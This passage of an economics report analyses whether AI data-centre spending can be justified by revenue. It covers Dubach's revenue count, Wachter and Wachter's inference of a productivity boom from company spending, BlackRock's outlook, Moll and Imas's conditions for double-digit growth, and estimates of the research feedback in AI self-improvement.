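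The highest figure, $1.478 trillion, is from another research firm, Gartner. It includes $298 billion of smartphones with AI features and $90 billion of personal computers, but only $14 billion of generative AI models. It also includes $477 billion of servers and chips, which are part of the cost of data centres. Comparing Gartner's total with required revenue would therefore count some of the spending on data centres as revenue that pays for them.

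Adding up AI companies' sales causes a similar problem, because it can count the same money more than once. Suppose a bank pays Microsoft to use a model made by OpenAI. Microsoft records the sale, and OpenAI records its share of the same money. Microsoft runs the model on servers it bought from Dell, which bought the chips from Nvidia, so both suppliers have recorded AI revenue too. But only the bank's payment comes from outside the industry.

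Dubach sorts the sellers into six layers, from chips to finished applications. Their combined AI revenue is $521 billion a year at the early 2026 rate. He removes the chip makers' revenue and keeps only the server makers' own margin. He then removes overlaps between the clouds and the AI companies, including about $11 billion that both Microsoft and OpenAI count and $7 billion that both Anthropic and its cloud partners count. This leaves about $123 billion.

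Dubach self-published the count, and some of it depends on his assumptions about resale. Only $63 billion to $73 billion comes from company accounts or figures executives gave when presenting results. The rest comes from press reports, other remarks by executives and outside estimates.

The figures also date quickly. Dubach counts Anthropic's revenue as $19 billion a year in March 2026. By July it was thought to have reached $60 billion, according to Fernholz's *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*. Using the July figure raises the total to about $165 billion. This is probably too low even for mid-2026, because the figures for OpenAI and the other sellers are from earlier in the year. But these are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is well above its revenue over the past twelve months.

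Some benefits to the owners of data centres don't appear as AI revenue. Meta, for example, uses AI to sell more effective advertisements and reports the income as advertising revenue. A calculation of required revenue has to count such gains, or it will undervalue Meta's data centres.

Data centre owners also don't receive everything that customers pay for AI. If an AI company spends half its revenue on renting computing power, its customers have to pay $638 billion a year for the owners to receive $319 billion. If customers pay less, investors can cover the shortfall for a while. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized* notes that many leading models lose money on each interaction. A cloud company can therefore earn its required revenue while the AI company that rents from it is running out of money.

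### How fast revenue would have to grow

If AI revenue was $165 billion a year in mid-2026, it would have to grow by 93 per cent over the next year to reach $319 billion. That would cover only the 2026 outlay. The existing $165 billion also has to pay for chips bought in earlier years, so the revenue needed is higher.

If the companies spent $725 billion every year from 2026 to 2030, required revenue would reach $1.6 trillion in 2031, about 1.4 per cent of today's world GDP. Revenue would have to grow by 57 per cent a year for five years to reach that level. If only AI's 65 per cent share of the spending is counted and buildings are assumed to last 20 years, required revenue falls to about $840 billion and the necessary growth to 38 per cent a year.

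At 57 per cent growth, revenue would reach the target in the final year but fall short by a total of about $860 billion between 2027 and 2030. The companies would have to make that up later to earn their 10 per cent return. Revenue that doubled every year would roughly keep pace from the start.

Spending is also unlikely to stay at $725 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Paying for that year's spending alone would take $440 billion of revenue a year. If worldwide investment follows Lee and Greenbaum's path, the required revenue in the spreadsheet reaches about $3 trillion in 2032, so revenue would have to grow by 62 per cent a year from mid-2026.

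The leading AI companies have grown faster than any of these rates. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to the reported $60 billion in July. But a company can grow quickly from $9 billion by winning customers in a few fields such as programming. Growth of 57 per cent in the year to 2031 would mean adding almost $600 billion of yearly sales.

Alphabet's spending can be compared with its sales growth without defining AI revenue. The company plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. If servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes, buildings last 20 years, and the return and margin are the same as before, that spending requires $63 billion of revenue a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $15.6 billion higher than a year earlier, or $62 billion annualized, so one of the largest spenders is adding sales at roughly the required rate. This is encouraging,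 but the comparison is loose because the increase includes sales of chips to other companies, and much of the equipment bought in 2026 has yet to earn anything.

The big cloud companies predict a sharp rise in free cash flow in 2028, Fernholz reports, citing a note by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo. Fernholz takes this to mean that they expect the chips to pay off that year. But free cash flow also rises when a company cuts capital expenditure, so a rise in 2028 wouldn't prove that the data centres had earned back their cost.

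### Are prices and chip lives too uncertain for such a sum?

The calculation may suggest more precision than is possible, because how long the chips will last and what AI will cost in three years are uncertain. This is a reasonable concern for a single year's outlay, where changing the chips' life from eight years to three more than doubles the required revenue. It matters less if the companies keep spending.

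| Life of all assets | Revenue needed for one year's outlay | Revenue needed if $725 billion is spent every year | Year the full amount is due | Growth needed from $165 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $486 billion | $1.5 trillion | 2029 | 107% a year |
| 5 years | $319 billion | $1.6 trillion | 2031 | 57% a year |
| 8 years | $226 billion | $1.8 trillion | 2034 | 35% a year |

If companies repeat the spending, the annual revenue they eventually need hardly depends on how long the assets last. Each asset needs to bring in less revenue per year if it lasts longer, but companies own more assets at once. The total even rises slightly with asset life, because investors want a return for waiting longer for their money. But longer-lived assets give companies much more time to reach that revenue. If chips last three years, AI revenue has to double every year until 2029, whereas if they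 last eight, it can grow at a rate that many successful software companies have managed.

Prices are at least as hard to predict. Dubach tracked what OpenAI charges developers for its best model to read a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The price fell from $30 in April 2023 to $1.25 in October 2025, so customers had to send 24 times as much text for OpenAI to earn the same amount. Within months, the price for the newest model had doubled to $2.50 instead of continuing to fall.

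Required revenue is a total, so the modeller can calculate it without knowing the price per token. If the price falls, customers have to buy more tokens to reach the same total. Falling prices also mean that more of the revenue has to come early, whereas the spreadsheet assumes that a data centre earns the same amount every year. If sales fall by 20 per cent a year as newer chips push rents down, they have to start at $455 billion instead of $319 billion to earn the same return. The real figure would be higher still, because electricity bills wouldn't fall with the rent.

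Delays have a similar effect. A data centre that opens a year late needs 10 per cent more revenue in every year it operates. Lee and Greenbaum describe waits for grid connections, permits, skilled workers and transformers.

The calculation is too uncertain to show whether companies are overbuilding. If the assets last eight years, the margin is 75 per cent and only AI's share of the outlay is counted, companies would need $118 billion of revenue a year to cover the 2026 spending, which is less than AI's annual revenue as of mid-2026. But if they repeated that spending every year, even under these favourable assumptions they would eventually need $945 billion a year, nearly six times the mid-2026 figure.

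## What do firms' spending plans imply about the boom they expect?

A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres presumably expects to profit from them. If it invests rationally, an outsider can work out from its spending how large a payoff it must expect, even if it never publishes a forecast. Economists call this method revealed preference because it infers what people believe from what they do. It reverses the approach of *GATE*, which calculates how much investment a known payoff would justify.

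A small sum shows the main difficulty. Suppose companies spend $700 billion and require a return of 10 per cent a year over four years. At the end the investment has to be worth 700 × 1.1^4, or $1.02 trillion. If the investment may fail and leave nothing, success has to be worth more:

payoff if it succeeds = 700 × 1.1^4 ÷ chance of success.

To justify $700 billion of spending, the payoff has to be about $2 trillion if the chance of success is 50 per cent, or about $5 trillion if it is 20 per cent. An outsider who sees only the spending can't tell whether the companies expect a large payoff that is fairly likely or a huge one that is unlikely. If the companies could sell failed data centres for half of what they cost, the two payoffs would fall to $1.7 trillion and $3.7 trillion, but the outsider still couldn't tell which one the companies expect.

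### Two sectors and a rare boom

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply the method to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the hedge fund Point72. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3),

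where *K* is the sector's capital and *z* is its productivity. In the AI sector, *z* occasionally jumps and stays at the new level. The authors call such a jump a rare boom.

Companies buy capital until another dollar's worth earns just enough to be worthwhile. In the AI sector that is 40 cents a year, which covers a 15 per cent return and 25 per cent for wear and obsolescence. A boom makes existing capital more productive, so companies buy more until capital has grown by the same factor as productivity, *z*. If capital grows 2.7-fold, productivity must therefore have grown 2.7-fold too. The required return does not affect this result if it is the same before and after the boom.

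A 2.7-fold rise in *z* corresponds to a smaller rise in total factor productivity. With the same capital, output rises by 93 per cent, and it reaches 2.7 times its old level only after companies add the extra capital. *z* also includes the sector's workforce, so hiring more people would look like a boom. Stronger demand for AI would too, because the equation doesn't include the price of what the sector sells.

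### From spending to a factor of 2.7

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the five companies, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figure comes mainly from company guidance. No company had published a plan for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from leases, customer contracts and recent growth. Their estimate looks reasonable next to Fitzgerald's guess of $1 trillion for four of the five companies. Still, when the paper came out in June 2026, three-quarters of the $2,452 billion it counts for 2024 to 2027 was for 2026, which was half over, and 2027, which hadn't begun.

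The calculation starts from the capital that existed before the boom. If $155 billion a year just replaced the quarter of the stock that wore out, the stock was worth $620 billion. The authors then suppose that the boom had happened by 2024 and that companies built all the extra capital at once. The $2,452 billion pays for three things:

- $155 billion replaces the old equipment that wears out in the first year.
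- $1,047 billion expands the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion.
- $1,250 billion replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

Only one boom size makes these add up to the observed total:

boom size = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69.

Other treatments of the same spending give different answers.

| Change to the calculation | Boom size |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
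| Spending in 2027 stays at its 2026 level | 2.4 |
| Capital wears out at 15 per cent a year | 2.2 |
| Companies add capital in the years when they actually spend the money | 3.5 |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and hasn't changed since | 4.4 |

The authors report the 2.2 in an appendix, where they allow for buildings that last longer than chips. They keep 2.7 because they regard the boom as a real change in productivity that shouldn't depend on an accounting convention. That reason is weak, because they infer the boom partly from the depreciation rate. But if the companies are right, every version implies that productivity in the AI sector at least doubled.

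The calculation also treats the boom as certain, which settles the question of probability by assumption. If companies also see a chance *p* that a boom will multiply productivity by *B* next year, the model's equation for desired capital becomes

*K* ∝ *z* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *B*^(2/3))^(3/2).

The same 2.7-fold rise in capital could then follow from any of these beliefs:

- A 2.7-fold boom has happened and companies expect no more.
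- A 1.9-fold boom has happened, with a 50 per cent chance of another of the same size.
- No boom has happened, but there is a 50 per cent chance of a 4.9-fold one.
- No boom has happened, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a 13.5-fold one.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge part of this. They write that if companies had foreseen further booms, the inferred boom would be somewhat smaller.

### How one boom becomes 5 to 58 points of GDP

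Before the boom, the AI sector produces 3.1 per cent of GDP in the model. Growing to 2.69 times its original size adds 1.69 times 3.1 per cent, or 5.2 per cent of GDP. The model's figure is 5.4 per cent because its companies hold slightly more capital in case another boom arrives.

They then assume a 50 per cent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. This assumption doesn't come from spending. It produces three scenarios, with zero, one or two further booms.

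| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed chance | Extra GDP, cumulative | AI share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The companies' spending accounts for the 5.4 points at the bottom of the range. The other 53 points depend on the coin tosses, although spending sets the size of each boom. Growth never becomes infinite, despite the label "singularity." The 58-point gain applies only once companies have finished building the capital they want. In 2030 the gain would be nearer 40 points, the figure in the paper's introduction, because companies in the model can close only a third of the gap between their actual and desired capital each year.

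Wachter and Wachter chose a 50 per cent yearly chance of a boom because it makes each year's outcome as uncertain as possible. They cite the wide spread of forecasts for artificial general intelligence, including a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. But those forecasts are about what machines will be able to do, and a machine that outperforms people need not raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of 2.7. The choice is also not neutral, because it implies a 75 per cent chance of at least one more boom within two years, after a period in which they put the yearly chance near zero.

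The average gain across the three scenarios is 26 points. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the average would be 8.5. The length of the window also matters. A third year of coin tosses would add a scenario with about 160 points of extra GDP, although the authors say that the orders of magnitude don't depend on the window they chose.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail risks. This amounts to rejecting the paper's 50 per cent probability for the transformative scenario, which is twice its probability for the moderate one.

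The moderate scenario adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter describe this as an order of magnitude above task-based estimates. That is true of Acemoglu's estimate, but Aghion and Bunel's implies about 1 point a year after extra investment. The part of the result that rests on spending therefore agrees fairly well with the higher estimates from a different method.

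Even the 5.4-point gain depends on more than spending data. The 3.1 per cent starting share is calculated by assuming that capital earns a third of the sector's income, not measured from AI sales. If capital earned 60 per cent, as it does for the data centres in the required-revenue spreadsheet, the starting share would be 1.7 per cent and the same boom would add about 3 points. The model also adds the two sectors' output at constant prices, so AI services don't become cheaper as they become plentiful and the Baumol effect can't reduce the gain. Readers can try other values in an Excel workbook, Wachter's *AI transition calculator*.

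### Growth and interest rates after 2030

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer the chance of a boom in each year after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were about 1 per cent of the share price in May 2026. If investors require a real return of 8 per cent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of that growth to AI booms. Since each boom raises dividends by 169 per cent, this implies a yearly chance of about 4 per cent.

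This step is less reliable than the estimate of the boom's size. Five percentage points of the 8 per cent return are an assumed premium for holding shares, and a premium of 3 points would lower the chance to 2.7 per cent. The dividend figure also leaves out the cash that many companies return by buying back their own shares. The long-run growth of 7 per cent a year in the paper's abstract comes from this calculation and is the AI sector's expected growth rate. The whole economy approaches that rate only as AI becomes nearly all of output.

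Faster but less certain growth would also raise the returns investors demand. If investors are fairly cautious, the interest rate on safe assets rises by about half a percentage point and the premium for holding shares by about 3 points in the limit where AI is the whole economy. Higher required returns make investment harder to justify, so the same spending implies a larger expected boom. If the AI sector's required return had already risen from 15 to 18 per cent, the spending through 2027 would imply a boom of 3.0 instead of 2.7.

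### Are the companies investing rationally?

The method shows what managers would have to believe to expect their spending to pay off, but Wachter and Wachter say it can't show whether the managers are right. They expect falling share prices, missed interest payments, perhaps bankruptcies, and lower GDP growth than in their scenarios if customers turn out not to want more AI at the price. None of the three scenarios includes this outcome, so 5.4 points is the bottom of the range only if the companies are right about the first boom.

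Rivalry can make total spending a misleading guide to the expected payoff, even when every company acts sensibly on its own beliefs. Suppose five companies each spend $150 billion to win a market worth $400 billion, and each gives itself a 40 per cent chance of taking all of it. Each expects to receive $160 billion, so each invests. Their chances add up to 200 per cent, but no company can see that from its own accounts. Together they spend $750 billion, and an outsider who trusted that total would infer a payoff of at least $750 billion, well above the market's actual worth.

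Wachter and Wachter answer this objection by repeating the calculation for each company as if it were the only one to survive. The boom needed is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. None of the five, then, has modest expectations that are masked by the average. But they may not all be right, because they are building for many of the same customers. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some of the five fail, less capital will be in use and GDP will grow less.

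A different problem is that companies may invest because they fear being left behind. A company that expects to lose $50 billion a year of existing profit without AI may rationally build data centres that bring in no new income. Avoiding that loss need not add anything to GDP. The calculation for each company has the same weakness, since it also treats all growth in spending as a response to higher productivity.

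Market power would instead raise the estimate of the boom, because a company that wants to keep prices high builds less than a competitive one would. Cautious managers would also invest too little. Wachter and Wachter think their numbers are conservative compared with what some executives say in public. They translate Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year, which would take about three further booms. But Amodei sells AI, so his optimism is poor evidence that the spending is cautious.

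Past investment manias are the hardest test of inferring a boom from firms' spending plans. Wachter and Wachter's closest comparison is with American railways, whose track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. About 63 per cent of it later disappeared, but over decades and because of cars and motorways. GDP per head nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. They conclude that a boom can leave too much capital behind and still reflect a real gain in productivity.

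That argument is good evidence about the technology but weaker support for inferring a boom from companies' spending. The method depends on companies expecting to earn their required return and being right, and GDP growth doesn't show that railway investors earned theirs. Track could also stay useful until demand caught up, whereas the paper assumes that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a less encouraging precedent. It peaked at about 1.5 per cent of US GDP, while the five companies' worldwide spending equals 2.4 per cent of US GDP in 2026. The same method applied to the fibre-optic cables of that time would have implied a large payoff, but demand didn't come in time to justify them.

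### BlackRock's comparison

In its *2026 Global Outlook* (2025), BlackRock Investment Institute asks whether the economy could produce enough revenue to justify the spending, without assuming that companies have judged it correctly. The institute is the research arm of the asset manager BlackRock, which was recommending US shares because of AI at the time. The institute collected estimates of AI investment from consultants, energy agencies and others, which ranged from $5 trillion to $8 trillion worldwide from 2025 to 2030.

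At the top of that range, the big US cloud companies' own sales would probably be too low for a return of 9 to 12 per cent. Analysts expected their combined yearly revenue to rise by $1.6 trillion by 2030, less than that return would require. Both the expected and the required revenue include unrelated sales, such as Amazon's retail business, so neither is comparable with the required revenue of data centres alone.

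BlackRock then supposes that AI adds 1.5 percentage points to US growth, and estimates that this would raise revenue across the economy by $1.1 trillion a year. But 1.5 per cent of US GDP is about $470 billion, so the $1.1 trillion probably includes sales between companies or several years of growth. BlackRock calculates that technology companies would gain $400 billion if their share of revenue rose from 25 to 35 per cent, which is roughly 35 per cent of the new $1.1 trillion. Adding this to the analysts' $1.6 trillion gives $2 trillion, which BlackRock thinks could provide a reasonable return.

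So the comparison works only if growth picks up and technology companies also capture a larger share of the gains. The required boost of 1.5 percentage points is nearly twice the boost in the Wachters' moderate scenario. BlackRock notes that steam, electricity and computers did not lift US growth above its trend of about 2 per cent for long. It thinks AI could conceivably break that trend by speeding up innovation itself. If growth stays on trend, AI spending on this scale would have to displace other spending and could push up inflation.

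Spending plans have grown since then. Seven companies, including Tencent and Alibaba, raised their planned investment for 2025 to 2030 from $2 trillion to nearly $6 trillion within a year, according to Business Today's *Beyond AI capex*. Subtracting the Wachters' figures for 2025 to 2027 leaves roughly $1.2 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030. In their model, replacing worn-out capital costs $441 billion a year after one boom and $1,186 billion after two. The new plans would therefore imply, under their method, that companies expect a second boom, even if customers had not bought any more than before.

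BlackRock has become more doubtful about this kind of inference. Its chief strategist for Italy, Bruno Rovelli, said at the presentation of the 2027 outlook that demand for infrastructure reveals fairly little about how much AI households and businesses will eventually want, the Italian news site TGCOM24 reports in *BlackRock*.

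## What must hold for double-digit growth?

Companies could be right about demand for their data centres and the whole economy could still grow slowly. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) ask what else would have to be true for growth of 10 per cent a year or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they group the answer into five conditions and argue that all of them must hold:

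- AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they doubt it will show up in GDP soon. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

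Their baseline is already a large acceleration, roughly doubling the economy in 15 years. Growth would probably climb towards its new rate gradually. If it rose steadily from 2 per cent, it would have to reach about 7.5 per cent in the fifteenth year to double the economy by then.

### A textbook model that explodes

Standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. Moll and Imas say that a modified version of the Solow model produces explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers. In the original model, which economists teach to undergraduates, a country saves a fixed share of its output and invests it in more capital. Capital normally has diminishing returns. If it earns a third of income, doubling it raises output by only 26 per cent.

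Automation weakens that limit by letting capital do the work of labour. If machines did 90 per cent of the work, doubling capital would raise output by 87 per cent, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one. If they did all of it, doubling capital would double output, and the economy would grow at a constant rate:

growth = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

Suppose a country saves 25 per cent of its output, a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year. The economy then grows by 15 per cent a year without any new inventions.

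Of these numbers, output per dollar of capital needs the most scrutiny. In Anthropic's model, today's economy has about 29 cents of GDP per dollar of capital, and depreciation is 5 per cent. With those values and the same saving rate, a fully automated economy would grow by only 2 per cent a year. Double-digit growth therefore requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce, as well as able to do everything.

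### How likely is each condition to fail?

Evidence for fast automation is weak so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives may be poor judges of systems that don't exist yet, but firms that expect such small gains are unlikely to reorganise quickly.

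Moll and Imas also reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers. A new worker can take over a whole job, but an employer whose AI system does most of a job still needs someone to do the rest.

The spending condition fails if people want things that AI can't fully produce. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources. As AI makes other things cheaper, the things it can't fully produce would hold back growth through the Baumol effect.

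The demand condition has a longer history. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's website, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an automated economy must eventually decline because the people who lose their wages are also its customers. But the income from automated production goes to the owners of the machines, and total demand holds up if they spend or invest it. Demand could fall short if firms expect too few future customers and stop investing, while the owners save money that nobody wants to borrow.

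Cyber incidents would have to be very large to matter on their own. An attack that stopped a tenth of the economy for a month would lower that year's GDP by 0.8 per cent. The losses would have to keep increasing every year to hold down growth for a decade. Fear of attacks could do more damage by making firms reluctant to hand work to AI, in which case this condition is part of the first.

### How many tasks would have to become free?

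The spending condition can be turned into a number with a simple bottleneck model. Suppose all tasks are equally important, only people do them at first, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Then suppose AI makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited, and the workers who did them spread out over the rest. Output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))².

One factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) arises because fewer tasks are scarce, and the other because each scarce task has more workers. If AI makes half of all tasks free, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and output quadruples. If it makes 30 per cent free, output roughly doubles.

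Ten years of 10 per cent growth would make the economy 2.59 times as large, which would require AI to make 38 per cent of tasks free. If the economy would have grown by 2 per cent a year anyway, 31 per cent is enough. A second decade at 10 per cent would raise the required share from 38 to 61 per cent. To sustain 10 per cent growth, AI would have to make 4.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks free every year.

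For an elasticity *σ* below one, the exponent is 1 ÷ (1 − *σ*), which is 2 when *σ* is 0.5. The answer therefore changes a lot with *σ*, which economists don't know well.

| Elasticity between tasks | Maximum output, 30% of tasks free | Maximum output, 50% of tasks free | Share needed for ten years of 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 38% |
| 0.5, workers cannot change tasks | 1.4 | 2.0 | 61% |
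| 0.8 | 5.9 | 32 | 17% |

Several simplifications make these ceilings too high. AI uses chips and electricity, so no task becomes free. Displaced workers won't all be as good at the remaining work as the people already doing it. The formula also leaves out ordinary buildings and equipment. If these account for a third of income and their quantity doesn't change, the fourfold gain shrinks to about 2.5-fold.

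Other simplifications make the ceilings too low. The formula leaves out new goods and holds people's productivity at the remaining tasks fixed, although better tools or new knowledge could raise it. The formula also assumes the same elasticity between every pair of tasks, which could bias the result in either direction.

The formula is still useful for checking rough claims. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that AI could boost manufacturing and professions such as law and banking, which make up about 20 per cent of the US and British economies. By its estimate, doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 13 per cent. But if AI made that 20 per cent of the economy free, output could rise by 56 per cent, or 4.6 per cent a year for ten years. The article's low figure therefore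 depends on a limit to how good AI becomes, as well as on the small share of the economy it affects.

### Weak links in the historical record

Economists call tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one weak links, because the scarcest of them limits total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use US data to estimate how much weak links slowed earlier automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper.

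The switch itself brings almost no gain, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, since machines keep improving faster than people:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people).

Total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate baseline growth at about −0.1 per cent. With capital earning 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even though the machines already in use would have improved just as fast.

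They choose an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour. They also note that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Computing became so much cheaper that people spent a smaller share of their income on it while using far more.

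Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the entire economy behaves as the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, incomes become infinite around 2060. Incomes explode only when machines take over the last weak links, so even this case gives little support for double-digit growth within 15 years.

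This is better evidence than a bottleneck example with invented numbers, but it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms have automated, because no official statistics record this. Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic" and label their results preliminary. A reader who thinks AI will automate work faster than the computer industry did can accept their history and still reject both projections.

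### The case for an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask what would happen if AI could replace human labour across the economy, so that labour no longer limited growth. As in *GATE*, investment could then add AI workers as well as machines, and those workers could also find new ideas. Doubling all inputs, including the AI workforce, would more than double output. The AI workforce could also grow much faster than any human population, and automating many tasks within a few years would bring a burst of extra output. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They consider such growth plausible but think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks in production could slow it.

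In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu answers the objection that double-digit growth has no precedent by pointing out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Their experience shows that a country can build factories and retrain workers at that speed. But those countries could copy technology and ways of organising work from elsewhere, while the United States would have to invent them.

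The elasticity between tasks may also be a poor guide to the long run. Jones and Tonetti point out that capital replaces labour more easily once firms can automate additional tasks. Scarcity encourages firms to do so. In the example where AI makes half of all tasks free, the average wage rises fourfold, so a company that builds a robot for one of the remaining tasks can charge far more for it. People can also change what they buy, and firms can redesign a product to avoid a step that only people can do. Weak links therefore slow growth only until firms automate them or find ways around them, which may happen much sooner than the historical data suggest.

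Research feedback could bring explosive growth forward. In Davidson and colleagues' model, a singularity occurs within six years with very little automation outside software research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 per cent of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. It also finds that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

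Growth becomes self-reinforcing once AI can do 13 per cent of tasks. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making those tasks free can raise output by at most 32 per cent. For explosive growth to continue, AI would have to keep taking over more tasks, or research would have to make people much more productive at the remaining ones.

### Is the research feedback strong enough yet?

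Tom Cunningham and eight other economists try to measure the feedback within AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which need less computing for the same result. Better algorithms in turn produce better AI. The economists call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. It requires

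return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1.

They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Their estimate of 6.5 means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the score. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

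The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimate that AI now makes them four times as productive, which the economists think is probably too high. If AI made no difference at the start of that period, the engineers' estimate implies that productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

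But 9 per cent is an average, and the economists believe the effect has been growing. If it had risen steadily from zero over those 16 points, it would now be about 18 per cent, above the threshold. The first term is uncertain too. The economists cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the average would already exceed it. But inputs may be growing faster than that, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

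In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and lasting acceleration. Their caution is fair, because the numbers are too uncertain to show that the feedback is below the threshold, let alone that it will stay there.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose a training process has two steps, and AI speeds up only one of them. Once that step takes almost no time, speeding it up further barely shortens the process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already runs at half the maximum possible speed can at most double its speed.

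The acceleration could also stay within a narrow set of skills. AI may improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but more slowly at managing a hospital or repairing a roof. The economists consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Moll and Imas's fifth condition could then hold inside AI companies without raising GDP much.

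Physical and political limits could also slow growth. Better algorithms may need larger computers to deliver their full benefit, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Multiplying the conditions

Moll and Imas give no probabilities for the individual conditions. If each of the five had a 70 per cent chance of holding and the conditions were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent.

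Multiplying the probabilities is wrong if the conditions have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI soon becomes able to do almost any job. If it does, each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 45 per cent chance. Every condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 40 per cent. The separate probabilities alone show only that the chance of all five holding is between zero and 70 per cent.

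A common cause can also make one condition more likely and another less likely. More capable AI makes fast automation more likely, but it can also make cyberattacks more damaging. Rapid automation takes away many people's wages, which makes it harder to find buyers for what is produced. The correct method is to estimate the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold, and then multiply the probabilities.

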